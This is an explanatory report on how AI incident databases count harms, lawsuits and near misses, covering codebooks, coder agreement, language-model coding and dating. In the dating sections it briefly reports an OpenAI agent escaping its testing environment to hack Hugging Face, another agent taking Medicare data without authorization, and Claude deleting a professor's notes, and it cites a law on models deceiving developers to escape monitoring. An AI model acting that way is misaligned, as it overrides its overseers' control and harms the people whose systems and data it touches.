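AIAAIC's treatment of lawsuits and regulatory actions is less clear than the AI Incident Database's. *The Agent Incident Registry* lists governance, risk, harm, sector and system among the things AIAAIC records, but it is unclear whether AIAAIC adds a lawsuit to an existing entry or creates a new one. A case can evidently include an official investigation without any confirmed harm. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analyzed 202 privacy and ethics cases from the repository, including risks that governments were investigating or that had drawn public criticism.

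### The rules side by side

| Kind of event | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm event | Incident | Incident | Incident |
| Near miss | Incident | Hazard, by the wording of the definitions | Incident, if a sudden public event could have caused harm |
| Hazard | Issue, outside the incident total | Hazard, inside the combined total | Incident if a sudden event reveals it; otherwise probably an issue |
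| Lawsuit | Response to an existing incident; starts a new one only if it reveals unrecorded harm | Complementary Information if the article is about a response; in practice sometimes an incident | Unclear |
| Regulatory action | Same as for a lawsuit | Complementary Information if the article is about a response; the label can vary with the coverage | Unclear; cases include risks under official investigation |
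| General policy news | No incident; a response only if tied to particular incidents | Complementary Information or unrelated; warnings and forecasts can become hazards | Unclear; possibly an issue |

The near-miss row matters most when comparing the AI Incident Database with the OECD monitor, because the two define "incident" differently. A rise in near misses would increase the AI Incident Database's incident count but not the OECD monitor's.

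The databases also differ on how closely AI must be connected to the harm. The AI Incident Database excludes a leak from a company's AI program if ordinary access controls failed and the AI did nothing to cause it. The OECD's wording includes indirect causes, and its software went beyond even that wording when it labeled Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian data centers an AI incident. AIAAIC's phrase "relating to" is broader still, and its repository also covers algorithms and automation that may not be AI. As more products include AI, the databases with broader criteria will count more events in which AI had little to do with the harm.

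### What published charts inherit

A chart of database totals reflects the database's rules about what to count, but its title rarely mentions them. The yearly chart in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses the AI Incident Database, so it includes near misses and leaves out issues. It should also leave out most later lawsuits, to the extent that editors followed the current rule in earlier years.

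The report's monthly chart uses data from the OECD monitor for February 2020 to February 2026, a period that includes the change of method in November 2024. The data is filtered to exclude hazards, which should also exclude most near misses. The filter does not remove governance events that the software has labeled as incidents.

Stanford HAI notes that both databases show a sharp increase, but they count different things. One includes near misses and depends on volunteers' submissions and editors' time. The other includes lawsuits more readily and depends on a classifier that changed partway through the period. Their agreement is still some evidence of a real rise because their faults differ, but it is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would provide, since both rely heavily on the press.

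The same report also includes figures from a survey by the AI Index and McKinsey, which used the OECD's definition of an incident and did not rely on news. The share of organizations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that had any, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Organizations may overlook or hide their own failures, but lawsuits against other companies and articles about future risks should not affect their answers. The results suggest that organizations already having incidents had more of them, but that the share of organizations affected did not grow.

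A chart can also keep its label after its data source changes. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) takes its numbers from the AI Incident Database through the 2025 AI Index. But "incidents and controversies" is AIAAIC's phrase, and the AI Incident Database has no category for controversies. The wording may be left over from an earlier series based on AIAAIC. It suggests a broader collection than the chart contains, while the chart's description, which mentions fatal accidents and wrongful arrests, suggests a narrower one that excludes near misses.

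Anyone extending an old series should check the source of each year's figure as well as the series title. Joining AIAAIC's counts to those of the AI Incident Database would produce a jump or a drop where they meet, even if both databases were complete. Relabelling the records does not solve this problem. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, for example, reclassifies records from the AI Incident Database by cause and type of risk, according to *The Agent Incident Registry*. This makes the records more useful, but the tracker still depends on the original editors' decisions about which incidents to include.

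### Why collect so broadly?

Most of the databases were not designed to produce a trend, and limiting them to confirmed harm because of these problems would serve their other purposes badly.

One of those purposes is accountability. Abercrombie and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to disclose problems that could lead to lawsuits or lost business. They want public records to help citizens and advocacy groups report violations, and to give journalists, investigators and auditors more information. An archive limited to confirmed harm would omit many of the cases that most need investigating.

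Prevention also requires records of events that hurt nobody. McGregor and colleagues argue that people should not need an example of damage before fixing a known weakness. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Deleting near misses from the AI Incident Database would make its harm count cleaner but remove one of the few public sources of near-miss data.

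Governance events are useful for learning about policy. The responses recorded in the AI Incident Database include suspended systems, corrected court filings, fines, compensation and new review procedures. When editors attach these to the original incident, researchers can find out which harms led to a remedy and how long it took, something they could not learn from a database of harms alone.

The case for a narrow definition is strongest where recording an incident creates a legal duty. Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" must involve actual harm, such as a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement of fundamental rights. Companies have between two and 15 days to report it, depending on the harm. Sidhu and colleagues compare this with California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models. The law's "critical safety incidents" include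 deaths and injuries from a loss of control, but also certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. New York has adopted the same definition. Mandatory reporting therefore does not guarantee a pure count of harm, since California's total would mix harmful events with events in which nobody was hurt.

A database can collect broadly and still support a narrow count if it labels each record. CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* recommends separating harm that occurred from harm that may yet occur, so that researchers can track the first and study the second. Its definition of AI harm requires that an entity experienced a harm event or harm issue, and that the harm is directly linked to the behavior of an AI system. The AI Incident Database acknowledges that not all of its incidents meet this definition.

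The databases mostly lack the labels needed to count harm events, so anyone who wants a count still has to do much of the sorting. In 2024, 214 incidents in the AI Incident Database had classifications under CSET's system, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). The database had grown to 1,460 incidents by the first half of 2026, and Sidhu and colleagues found that none of its several classification systems covered all of them.

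## Sorting the records by type

Analysts who sort the records themselves need a codebook, a written set of fields with rules for filling them in, so that two people reading the same record give the same answers. A workable codebook has seven fields.

| Field | Answers | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI role | Yes, no, unclear | Yes if the behavior or use of an AI system contributed to the harm, or could contribute to it. An attack on an AI company or its data center does not qualify by itself. |
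| Harm occurred | Yes, alleged, no, unclear | Yes if the harm has already happened. Alleged if the only support is the claim of a party to a dispute. No if somebody has merely announced or predicted the harm. |
| Near miss | Yes, no | Yes if harm would have followed had something outside the AI system not prevented it. |
| Hazard | Yes, no | Yes if harm could plausibly follow but has not. Warnings, forecasts and test results belong here. |
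| Governance action | Yes, no | Yes if a litigant, court, regulator, legislature or company has acted on an AI harm or risk, or formally proposed to. A warning is not enough. |
| Kind of action | Lawsuit; court or police action; regulatory action; law or government policy; company measure | Choose all that apply. |
| Occasion | Harm, response, neither | Identify the new development that prompted the record. |

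A record describes a harm event if the first two answers are both yes.

### The order of decisions

Coders should read the source before they look at the database's own label, which could sway them. They then fill in the fields from top to bottom. Harm comes before governance because a coder who starts by recording a lawsuit may never ask whether anybody was hurt. Near misses and hazards matter mostly when no harm has occurred, though one article can report both an injury and a wider danger. Coders answer the governance question for every record, whatever the earlier answers.

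The coder records the occasion last because identifying it requires knowing about both the harm and the response. If there would have been no news that day without the lawsuit, fine or legislation, the occasion is the response.

A lawsuit over an injury fits two types, and separate yes/no fields record both. A single field with exclusive labels would be simpler, but coders would need a rule for choosing between the two, and any change in that rule would change the trend. The OECD monitor appears to follow such a rule. The explanation in its entry on Australia's new AI regulator says that the regulatory plans "do not override the incident classification". Analysts can combine separate fields into one label later, under any rule, but they can't recover the fields if only the label was recorded.

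Overlap is common. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* assigned kinds of response to 6,893 records from the three main databases, with an average of 3.4 to 3.7 per record, depending on the database. Legal or regulatory action appeared in 33.5% to 44.6% of records. These shares exclude the 2,803 records in which the software found no response.

The same taxonomy draws useful boundaries between kinds of action. If a regulator issues an order and the company then rewrites its policies, the order and the rewrite get separate labels. Court-ordered damages count as both a court action and compensation.

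### Four records from the OECD monitor

Four entries from October and November 2026 show how the fields work. The monitor labeled two of them incidents and two hazards, but all four made the news because of a governance action.

| Entry | Monitor's label | AI role | Harm occurred | Hazard | Governance action | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU border agency sues over its entry system | Incident | Yes | Yes | No | Lawsuit | Response |
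| Australian class action against Meta | Incident | Yes | Alleged | No | Lawsuit | Response |
| Norway restricts data centers | Hazard | Yes, indirectly | No | Yes | Government policy | Response |
| Microsoft lobbies against a ban on components | Hazard | No | No | Yes | Proposed government policy | Response |

The EU agency eu-LISA sued IBM, Atos and Leonardo over delays and failures in a biometric system for checking travelers at the border. According to the OECD entry, the failures had caused long airport queues. The explanation for the label reads, in part, "The harm is realized and directly linked to the AI system's use". That fairly describes the queues, assuming the biometric recognition was what failed. The explanation also treats the lawsuit as confirmation of how serious the harm was, although a lawsuit shows only that the agency was willing to go to court.

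In the Australian case, eight people accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram in ways that fostered addiction and exposed minors to harmful content. The OECD explanation classifies the event as an incident because the lawsuit "alleges that this AI-driven design has directly led to harm". The codebook's "alleged" label records the claim without treating it as established. Analysts can then count harm events with and without such claims to see whether the trend depends on them.

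Norway's government restricted new data centers because it feared power shortages and higher prices. The monitor classified this as a hazard because "no actual harm has yet occurred but there is a credible risk". The codebook also classifies it as a hazard, but records that a government acted as well.

Microsoft was lobbying the Trump administration against a proposed ban on Chinese optical components for AI data centers. According to the monitor's explanation, the article is about "lobbying and policy deliberations rather than a realized AI Incident". The danger is data theft through hardware, and an AI system would contribute nothing to it, so the AI role is "no" and the record is excluded from any count of AI hazards. The governance action is the proposed ban rather than the lobbying, since the lobbying opposes a safeguard.

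The monitor has a class for governance news, "Complementary Information", but according to the OECD explanation, the Microsoft article does not qualify because it does not "respond to a past incident". If the software applies that reasoning consistently, it will tend to classify rules against future risks as hazards, while it can classify lawsuits over past harm as incidents. Filtering out the hazards would then remove the rules but leave the lawsuits, which are also governance events.

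### Forty records under the codebook

The four entries come from two lists of 20 records each, nearly all dated October 21–22 or November 9–10, 2026. Applying the codebook to the OECD summaries of all 40 gives this tally:

| Result under the codebook | Labeled incident | Labeled hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm occurred and AI contributed | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Harm alleged only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
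| Near miss | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Hazard | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| AI had no causal role | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Unclear | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| All records | 27 | 13 | 40 |

The tally is only an illustration, because it covers about four days of news and depends on one reading of short summaries. Another coder would probably classify several records differently. Still, only 16 of the 27 incidents are clearly harm events.

One near miss is a Sydney teenager's terror plot, which he planned with help from ChatGPT but never carried out. In the other, Anthropic's Claude mistakenly deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which the professor later got back. A coder could reasonably count the temporary loss as harm. The two hazards labeled as incidents are job cuts that Qantas and Barclays had announced but apparently not yet made.

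Some records are unclear because the monitor's text is inconsistent. The entry on a police warning in Hyderabad is labelled a hazard on the grounds that no harm has occurred, but its summary describes AI-assisted attacks "resulting in significant financial fraud". Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by most websites, appear in three records, two of them incidents and one a hazard. The 16 records of harm therefore describe at most 15 distinct harms.

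Seven of the 40 headlines lead with a response: the four entries above, the Australian regulator, a possible TikTok ban in Spain, and US banks' restrictions on AI agents. Five more records have headlines about harm or a plot, but their summaries mention a legal step that may have prompted the coverage, such as a conviction, a guilty plea or an arrest. A response therefore prompted between 7 and 12 of the records, and coders who read only the headlines will count 7.

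### A larger example from AIAAIC

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* applied overlapping codes to many more records. In September 2024 its researchers downloaded 622 AIAAIC reports of events from 2023 and 2024, and selected those tagged as privacy or ethical issues. After a few additions and a round of screening, 202 remained. Each week, two researchers independently coded the same batch, then met to resolve disagreements.

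| Consequence (a report can have several) | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete harm | 90 | 45% |
| Public backlash or concern | 91 | 45% |
| Legal action or penalty | 42 | 21% |
| Corrective action by the developer | 20 | 10% |
| Restriction or abandonment of the system | 17 | 8% |
| Potential harm | 10 | 5% |
| Official investigation announced | 3 | 1% |

Fewer than half of these "incidents" involved concrete harm. Legal action was coded separately, so it did not replace harm as it could if each report had only one label. But the legal action code is broad, covering expulsions and formal objections as well as lawsuits, fines and arrests. The totals also don't show how many of the 42 legal actions concerned one of the 90 harms. Finding that out requires the coding of each report, which the researchers published.

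According to the study, the 45% is a sign that the effects of AI incidents are shifting from direct harm toward backlash and penalties. The data are not enough to support this, because the study covers a single period. AIAAIC also sets out to collect controversies, so a large share of backlash is to be expected.

A small check in the same study shows that relying on a database's existing tags is risky. The researchers read 20 reports that AIAAIC had not tagged as privacy or ethical issues, and 12 of them fit the study's definitions. If that proportion held for the roughly 410 untagged reports, the tags missed about 250 relevant reports, more than they found. Twenty reports are too few for a precise figure, but the tags clearly missed many relevant reports.

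### Measuring whether coders agree

A codebook is only useful if different people apply it in the same way. The standard check is double coding, in which two people code the same records independently and compare their answers before any discussion. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* double-coded 150 of its 1,331 incidents. Agreement was acceptable for types of harm but only moderate for the ways systems failed.

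The percentage of records on which two coders agree can mislead, especially when a category is rare. If each coder finds five near misses among 100 records, with none in common, they still agree on 90 records because both answered "no" to those.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

P_o is the observed share of matching answers, and P_e is the share expected if each coder had given the same number of yeses at random. In the near-miss example, P_e is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so κ is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05, which is slightly worse than chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement. By a common convention, values above 0.6 count as substantial agreement and values above 0.8 as almost perfect.

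In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and a human annotator judged whether 300 records involved a court or law enforcement. Both answered yes for 50 records and no for 247, and only the human answered yes for the other three. The observed agreement (P_o) is 0.990 and the agreement expected by chance (P_e) is 0.716, so κ is 0.965.

Kappa should also be reported with an uncertainty interval, particularly when there are few items to compare. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of security risks with a ranking based on incidents and found a weighted κ of 0.20. The 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement may have been no better than chance.

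Researchers should calculate κ separately for each field, since a high average can hide a low value in one field. When a field's κ is low, the usual fix is to clarify the rule and then have both coders code records that neither has seen.

### Language models as coders

Few teams can read thousands of records by hand, so many now use language models. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo look for actions meant to repair harm in 1,060 AIAAIC incidents. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes, uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to classify the AI Incident Database. The published checks on such coding vary a good deal:

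| Source | What the model coded | Between humans | Model against humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When AI Fails, What's Next?* | 32 kinds of response | κ = 0.76 | κ = 0.84 and 0.88 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Injury or damage from self-driving vehicles | κ = 0.56 | κ = 0.69 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Chatbots and self-harm | κ = 0.68 | κ = 0.81 |
| *What Comes After Harm?* | Actions to repair harm | 93% reliability | 87% accuracy |
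| Mylius | Severity of harm | Not given | About 20% of incidents off by 1 or 2 points |

In the first three rows, the model agreed with people more closely than people agreed with one another. This makes models credible coders, but agreement with people does not guarantee correct answers. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, for example, the annotators saw only the statements that the model had extracted from each article, so they could not have noticed if it had missed a lawsuit. In a separate check of 100 articles, a second model rated 86.7% of the extracted statements as faithful to the source.

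The annotators and GPT-5-mini also worked without the taxonomy's boundary rules, because its developers had left them out of the prompt. A project that uses a codebook should give every coder, human or machine, the full rules.

Models may be better at recognizing a response than at deciding whether harm occurred. Mengesha and colleagues measured agreement on whether a record described the specified harm. For self-driving vehicles, κ was only 0.51 between the model and humans, compared with 0.80 between humans. For chatbots, the two values were close (0.83 and 0.87). Only three or four people rated each topic, so these figures are rough, but they suggest focusing limited human review time on the harm field.

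The MIT tracker uses a model to rate harm in two steps. The model first summarizes each incident, lists the reported harms and assigns a type of risk. In a second request, it rates severity from the list of harms alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to errors. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) used a version with 1,498 incidents and 30 ratings for each, covering direct, indirect and inferred severity for ten kinds of harm. The direct ratings are the better starting point for finding harm that occurred, since the inferred ones may go beyond what the sources report. None of the fields Mylius describes separates a lawsuit from the harm that led to it.

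Booth (2026) reported in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that the tracker's coding had not yet been fully validated in January 2026. The article still used the coded data to identify trends, including an eightfold rise since 2022 in malicious uses of AI and a fall in reports of discrimination in 2025. The eightfold rise would probably remain despite a fair amount of coding error, but a small fall in one category might not.

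### Correcting a misclassified share

Coding errors do less damage if their rates are known. Two rates are enough for a yes/no field. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the coder flags, and *specificity* is the share of other records that the coder correctly leaves unflagged. If p is the true share of harm events and q the flagged share, then

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

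The first term is the true cases found, and the second is the false alarms. Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a model flags 30% of records as harm events, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true share of harm events is (0.30 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.75, or 33%. Of 1,000 records, 333 would be harm events. The model would find 267 of them and wrongly flag 33 other records, for a total of 300 flagged records.

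Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. It corrects the total but doesn't identify which records are wrong. The result is also sensitive to the inputs: with a specificity of 0.90 instead of 0.95, the answer in the example falls from 33% to 29%. If harm events are so rare that the flagged share is below the false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number, which means the error rates are wrong or the sample is too small.

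The rates have to come from records that careful human coders have checked. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, GPT-5-mini had a sensitivity of 50/53, or 94%, for court and law-enforcement actions, and no false alarms, if the second annotator's labels are treated as correct. But that sample was balanced across the 32 kinds of response using the model's own labels. It is safer to estimate the rates for the formula from checked records that are drawn at random or weighted back to their true proportions.

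Even constant error rates can distort a trend. Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable biases cancel out when analysts compare two periods under a fixed method, which is true of a steady undercount but not of false alarms. If the true share of harm events doubled from 20% to 40%, the model in the example would flag 20% and then 35%, so the doubling would look like a 75% rise.

### When the coding model changes

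Changing the person or model that classifies records partway through a series can create a trend where none exists. Suppose a database adds 1,000 records a year, exactly a third of them harm events, and the analyst switches to a newer model in year 2. If the newer model labels more records as harm events than the old one did, the data will show an increase that didn't happen.

| Invented data | Year 1, old model | Year 2, new model |
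|---|---|---|
| True harm events | 333 | 333 |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Records flagged as harm | 300 | 383 |

Flagged harm rises by 28%, although actual harm has not changed, because the new model misses fewer real cases and raises more false alarms. Applying the formula to each year with that year's error rates makes the trend flat again, but only if somebody measured the rates for both models.

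This could easily happen in practice, because the MIT tracker sends its requests to "the latest version of Claude Sonnet", according to Mylius. If the tracker codes only new incidents each time, different models will have coded the earlier and later parts of the series. Mengesha and colleagues record the exact model for every run, so a switch would at least be visible. However, they tested one model in a single run, so it is unknown how much their results would vary between runs or models.

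Whenever the model, the prompt or the codebook changes, the analyst should recode every old record and republish the whole series. Language models make this practical, and Mylius cites the ability to reclassify old data as one of the main reasons for automating. The analyst should also keep the earlier codes, because comparing them with the new ones shows how much of any revision comes from the change in coding.

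Recoding uses the same model for every year, but its accuracy may vary by year. Links to old articles stop working, which leaves the model with less text for earlier records, and reporters' descriptions of AI change over time. A newer model's training data may also include the outcome of an old lawsuit, leading it to code as fact what the article only alleged. The human-checked records should therefore include some from every year, with error rates calculated separately for early and late periods.

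## Linking follow-ups to the original harm and dating it

Once the records are coded, analysts should trace each record that a lawsuit, fine or new law prompted to the harm behind it before they delete any. Deleting all of these governance records would be the quickest way to count harm and would remove duplicates, but it would also remove harms that nobody had recorded until somebody sued.

Suppose a database has 70 records of separate harm events and 30 of governance events. Of the 30, 18 concern harms already among the 70, seven each concern a different harm that has no other record, and five concern no particular harm. The correct count is 77 harm events. Counting every record gives 100, while deleting all the governance records gives 70, which misses 9% of the harm events. This second error grows as lawsuits reveal more unrecorded harms. With 14 such harms instead of seven, deletion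 would miss 17%.

### Three outcomes for a governance record

Tracing a follow-up to the original harm starts with a search for details likely to appear in both the old and the new coverage, such as the victim, the AI system, the place and any case name.

| What the search finds | What to do | Effect on the harm count |
|---|---|---|
| The harm already has a record | Attach the governance record to it as a follow-up event | None |
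| There is a particular harm, but no record of it | Add a harm event at its event date and attach the governance record | One more, in the period when the harm occurred |
| There is no particular harm | Move the record to a governance series, a separate count of governance events by their own dates | None |

Norway's restrictions on data centers belong in the governance series because no particular harm prompted them. By contrast, a UK High Court ruling found that Sky Betting & Gaming had unlawfully used automated profiling and targeted marketing to exploit a recovering problem gambler. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the case among records the AI Incident Database added from February to April 2026, with an incident date of July 28, 2017. Deleting the record because it involves a court decision would lose a harm event, and counting it in 2026 would place the harm more than eight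 years late.

Follow-up records attached to a harm event should keep their own dates, so that analysts can still count them in the governance series. Australia's planned AI regulator, for example, is a response to one breach of a government website, but it is also a policy of general interest because its standards would apply to every company that offers the most advanced models in Australia.

Some searches for the original harm will be inconclusive, often because a complaint leaves out names and dates. Analysts can mark these links as unclear and calculate the harm count twice, once treating the unclear cases as new harms and once treating them as duplicates.

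### Many suits over one harm, and one suit over many

An injury can lead to several lawsuits, and a lawsuit can cover several injuries. A spreadsheet with one row per event can't represent this well, so it helps to keep a list of harm events, a list of follow-up events, and a table with one row for each linked pair.

| Follow-up event (invented data) | Harm event |
|---|---|
| Family's lawsuit | A |
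| Shareholders' lawsuit | A |
| Regulator's fine | A |
| Class action | B |
| Class action | C |

The table has five rows, but only three distinct harm events and four distinct follow-ups. Counting rows would overstate both.

Deciding how many harm events a group lawsuit contains is harder. Atherton and McGregor usually prefer separate incidents when sources independently document distinct victims, dates, countries or mechanisms. They allow one incident for a coordinated campaign with the same actors, tools, targets and objective.

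Under this approach, an analyst could count eight harm events from a complaint that describes eight people's injuries, each with its own date and circumstances, but not thousands from a complaint alleging that a product hurt thousands of unnamed users. The AI Incident Database, for instance, has one record for Baltimore's lawsuit against DraftKings and FanDuel, although the city alleged that the betting companies had used machine learning to exploit vulnerable gamblers in general. The analyst can store the alleged number of victims in a separate field, where it may help estimate severity without changing the count.

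The analyst has to use the same rule for the whole series, whichever one they choose. In mass litigation, such as the lawsuits over social media addiction, switching from counting one harm event per lawsuit to counting one per product could change the total more than any real trend would.

When the database has one record for a fraud campaign and another for one of its victims, the analyst should count either the campaign or its individual events. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to link such records as related incidents, which makes the overlap easier to find.

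### Choosing the date

A harm event belongs in the period when the harm happened, but sources often don't give that date. Atherton and McGregor set out an order of preference for the AI Incident Database:

1. The date of the harmful event.
2. The date when harm first occurred, if it was ongoing.
3. The earliest identifiable event in a bounded series, such as the first transaction in a fraud.
4. The date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, if nobody can establish when the underlying event happened.
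5. The first public report of the harm.
6. The publication date of the source that the editor used to create the record.

The filing date of a lawsuit is only a fallback, and an editor who uses it should explain why in a note. Using it can move a harm into a different year. A lawsuit filed in January 2026 alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged a Colorado man's suicide. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to November 2, 2025, but a series based on filing dates would have counted it in 2026.

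Published lists don't always use the date of the harm. In its 2025 AI Index, Stanford HAI listed the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III under October 23, 2024, the date of news coverage of the lawsuit against Character.AI. Setzer had died that February. Either date gives the same yearly total, but a quarterly chart would show the death three quarters late.

Fallback dates can also put a harm in the wrong year. One record that Atherton lists concerns deepfake images of the Irish broadcaster Gráinne Seoige, which circulated during Ireland's 2024 general election campaign. The record is dated February 16, 2025, presumably the date of a later report. Such errors may be common, since Allmendinger and colleagues found long gaps between harms and their record dates.

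A field for the type of date (event, filing, first report or publication) is therefore worth adding, so that the analyst can recalculate the trend using only records with true event dates. If the result changes a lot, the dating accounts for part of the trend. A filing date is still useful in this check because an injury described in a lawsuit must have begun before that date.

Giving an ongoing harm a single date hides how long it lasted. If a hiring system discriminated against applicants from 2021 to 2025, the harm counts once, in 2021. That is correct for a count of new harm events, but it doesn't mean the system did no harm in later years.

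### The OECD monitor's four-day window

The OECD monitor has no comparable procedure for finding the original date. It adds articles to an event for four days after the event first appears, which covers the peak of most news coverage. According to the OECD, later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". The monitor's grouping step can still merge the two events, but coverage of a lawsuit or new law months later may not resemble the original story closely enough to be merged.

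The OECD monitor labeled its November 10, 2026, entry on Australia's planned AI regulator an "AI Incident", explaining that the incident "has already occurred and caused harm". The software seems to have checked whether the article described a harm, but not whether the harm was new.

According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent took information from a Medicare statistics portal without authorization on June 18. OpenAI informed the government in September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the regulator on November 10. The news that prompted the OECD entry came 145 days after the harm.

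Incident 1707 in the AI Incident Database covers the same breach, dated June 18, 2026, and has five reports attached. An analyst using the OECD data should link the November entry to the June breach rather than count it as a harm event in November. The harm count gains one event in June if the monitor has no separate entry for the breach, and otherwise stays the same.

Duplicates can appear within days as well. From July 11 to 13, 2026, another OpenAI agent that had escaped its testing environment attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. The monitor has at least three entries about the breach:

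- July 23: OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026) covers a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous models.
- July 25: OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) covers the attack itself and the FBI's involvement.
- July 28: OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) adds a second victim, a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

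The first two entries are only two days apart, so the four-day limit can't be the whole explanation. The step that groups similar events must also have failed to link them. The AI Incident Database's rules would classify the bill as a response and keep later reports that add victims with the original incident. Unless the attack on the Modal Labs customer was a separate event, the three entries should count as one harm event in mid-July.

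The gap can be much longer. An entry dated November 9, 2026, concerns four cases of students in South Korea cheating in exams with AI smart glasses. According to the OECD summary, schools detected the cases in 2023. If the software got that year right, the monitor dated them about three years late.

### Backfill and the apparent drop in recent harm

Dating harms correctly creates another problem, because many of them are added to the database long after they happened. These late additions are called *backfill*. The most recent periods have had the least time to receive backfill, so their counts look too low.

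Atherton lists 109 incident IDs that the AI Incident Database added from February to April 2026, and notes that they do not all describe events of those months. Sorting them by incident date gives this breakdown:

| Incident date | New records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| February–April 2026 | 45 | 41% |
| January 2026 | 17 | 16% |
| 2025 | 33 | 30% |
| 2024 | 10 | 9% |
| 2017–2023 | 4 | 4% |

Fewer than half of the new records were for events in the three months when editors added them. Of the 45 that were, 24 have dates in February, 15 in March and six in April. The decline is probably because editors had three months to find February's incidents and only a few weeks to find April's. A chart made at the end of April, before more records were backfilled, could therefore mislead readers into thinking that incidents had fallen by 75% in two months.

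Some of the backfill came from Atherton's search of news and fact-checking services in Southeastern Europe for incidents the database had missed. Seven of the ten records for 2024 involve Croatian or Bulgarian public figures, mostly in fake advertisements for medical products.

The same delays cause the opposite error in the OECD monitor. It tends to date late-reported harms by their news coverage, so old harms inflate the counts for recent months instead of adding to earlier ones. Once an analyst moves those records to their event dates, the monitor's counts for recent months will also look too low.

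### How the AI Index's totals changed

Comparing successive editions of the AI Index gives a rough measure of backfill over a year. The 2025 edition lists 233 incidents for 2024, a 56.4% rise, which implies 233 / 1.564 = 149 incidents for 2023. The 2024 edition listed only 123 for 2023, a 32.3% increase, which implies 93 for 2022.

| Year of incidents | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
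|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 93 (implied) | – | – |
| 2023 | 123 | 149 (implied) | – |
| 2024 | – | 233 | 233 |
| 2025 | – | – | 362 |

The total for 2023 rose by 21% between the two editions. The 56.4% increase for 2024 is therefore measured from a count that editors had been adding to for another year, while the 2024 count was new. Between the first published counts for each year, the total rose from 123 to 233, an increase of 89%.

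The published 55% increase for 2025 probably already compares first counts, since the 2024 figure of 233 did not change between editions. The database was still gaining 2024 incidents in spring 2026, so an updated total would probably have been higher. If the 233 was not updated, growth in first counts slowed from 89% to 55%, whereas the published rates of 56% and 55% make growth look steady.

The evidence for this slowdown is tentative. The editions don't give the exact day of each count, and a count taken in December would miss more incidents than one taken in March. A more thorough search by the database's editors in 2024 would also have raised that year's first count. But the revision is large enough that the published growth rates are not good evidence that incidents are growing at a constant pace.

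### Correcting for reporting delay

Analysts can correct for backfill if they know how quickly records for earlier periods arrived. They need a reporting-delay table, with a row for each period of harm and a column for each later count. In this invented example, no further records arrive after two years.

| Year of harm (invented data) | First count | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
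| Year 1 | 80 | 95 | 100 |
| Year 2 | 160 | 190 | – |
| Year 3 | 240 | – | – |

The first row gives the completeness at each age: 80% at the first count and 95% a year later. If the other years fill up at the same pace, then

estimated final count = records so far / completeness at that age.

Year 2 will end up with 190 / 0.95 = 200 harm events and year 3 with 240 / 0.80 = 300. Growth falls from 100% to 50% in the corrected counts (100, 200 and 300), but the latest available counts (100, 190 and 240) make it appear to fall from 90% to 26%. The first counts (80, 160 and 240) give the same growth rates as the corrected counts, so an analyst who only wants the growth rate can compare counts of the same age without estimating completeness.

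For the AI Incident Database's total of 362 in 2025, the result depends on the assumed completeness:

| Assumed completeness | Estimated final total for 2025 | Records still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 402 | 40 |
| 80% | 453 | 91 |
| 70% | 517 | 155 |

The 80% figure is an assumption, but it is plausible because the first count for 2023 was 83% of the total a year later, and that later total was probably incomplete too. If Stanford HAI counted the 2025 incidents before February 2026, the 33 that editors added over the next three months would already have raised the total to 395.

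Correcting only the latest year would exaggerate growth. Comparing the corrected 453 with the uncorrected 233 for 2024 gives an increase of 94%. If the 2024 count was also 80% complete, its final total would be about 291, and growth would be 55%, the same as before the correction.

To build a delay table, the analyst needs to know when each harm happened and when its record entered the database. Dated copies of the database provide the entry dates. For the AI Incident Database, ID numbers are a rough substitute because editors assign them in sequence. Estimates of the delay should come from older periods. At the end of April, for example, every recorded April incident has a delay of less than a month because the slower ones have not been entered yet.

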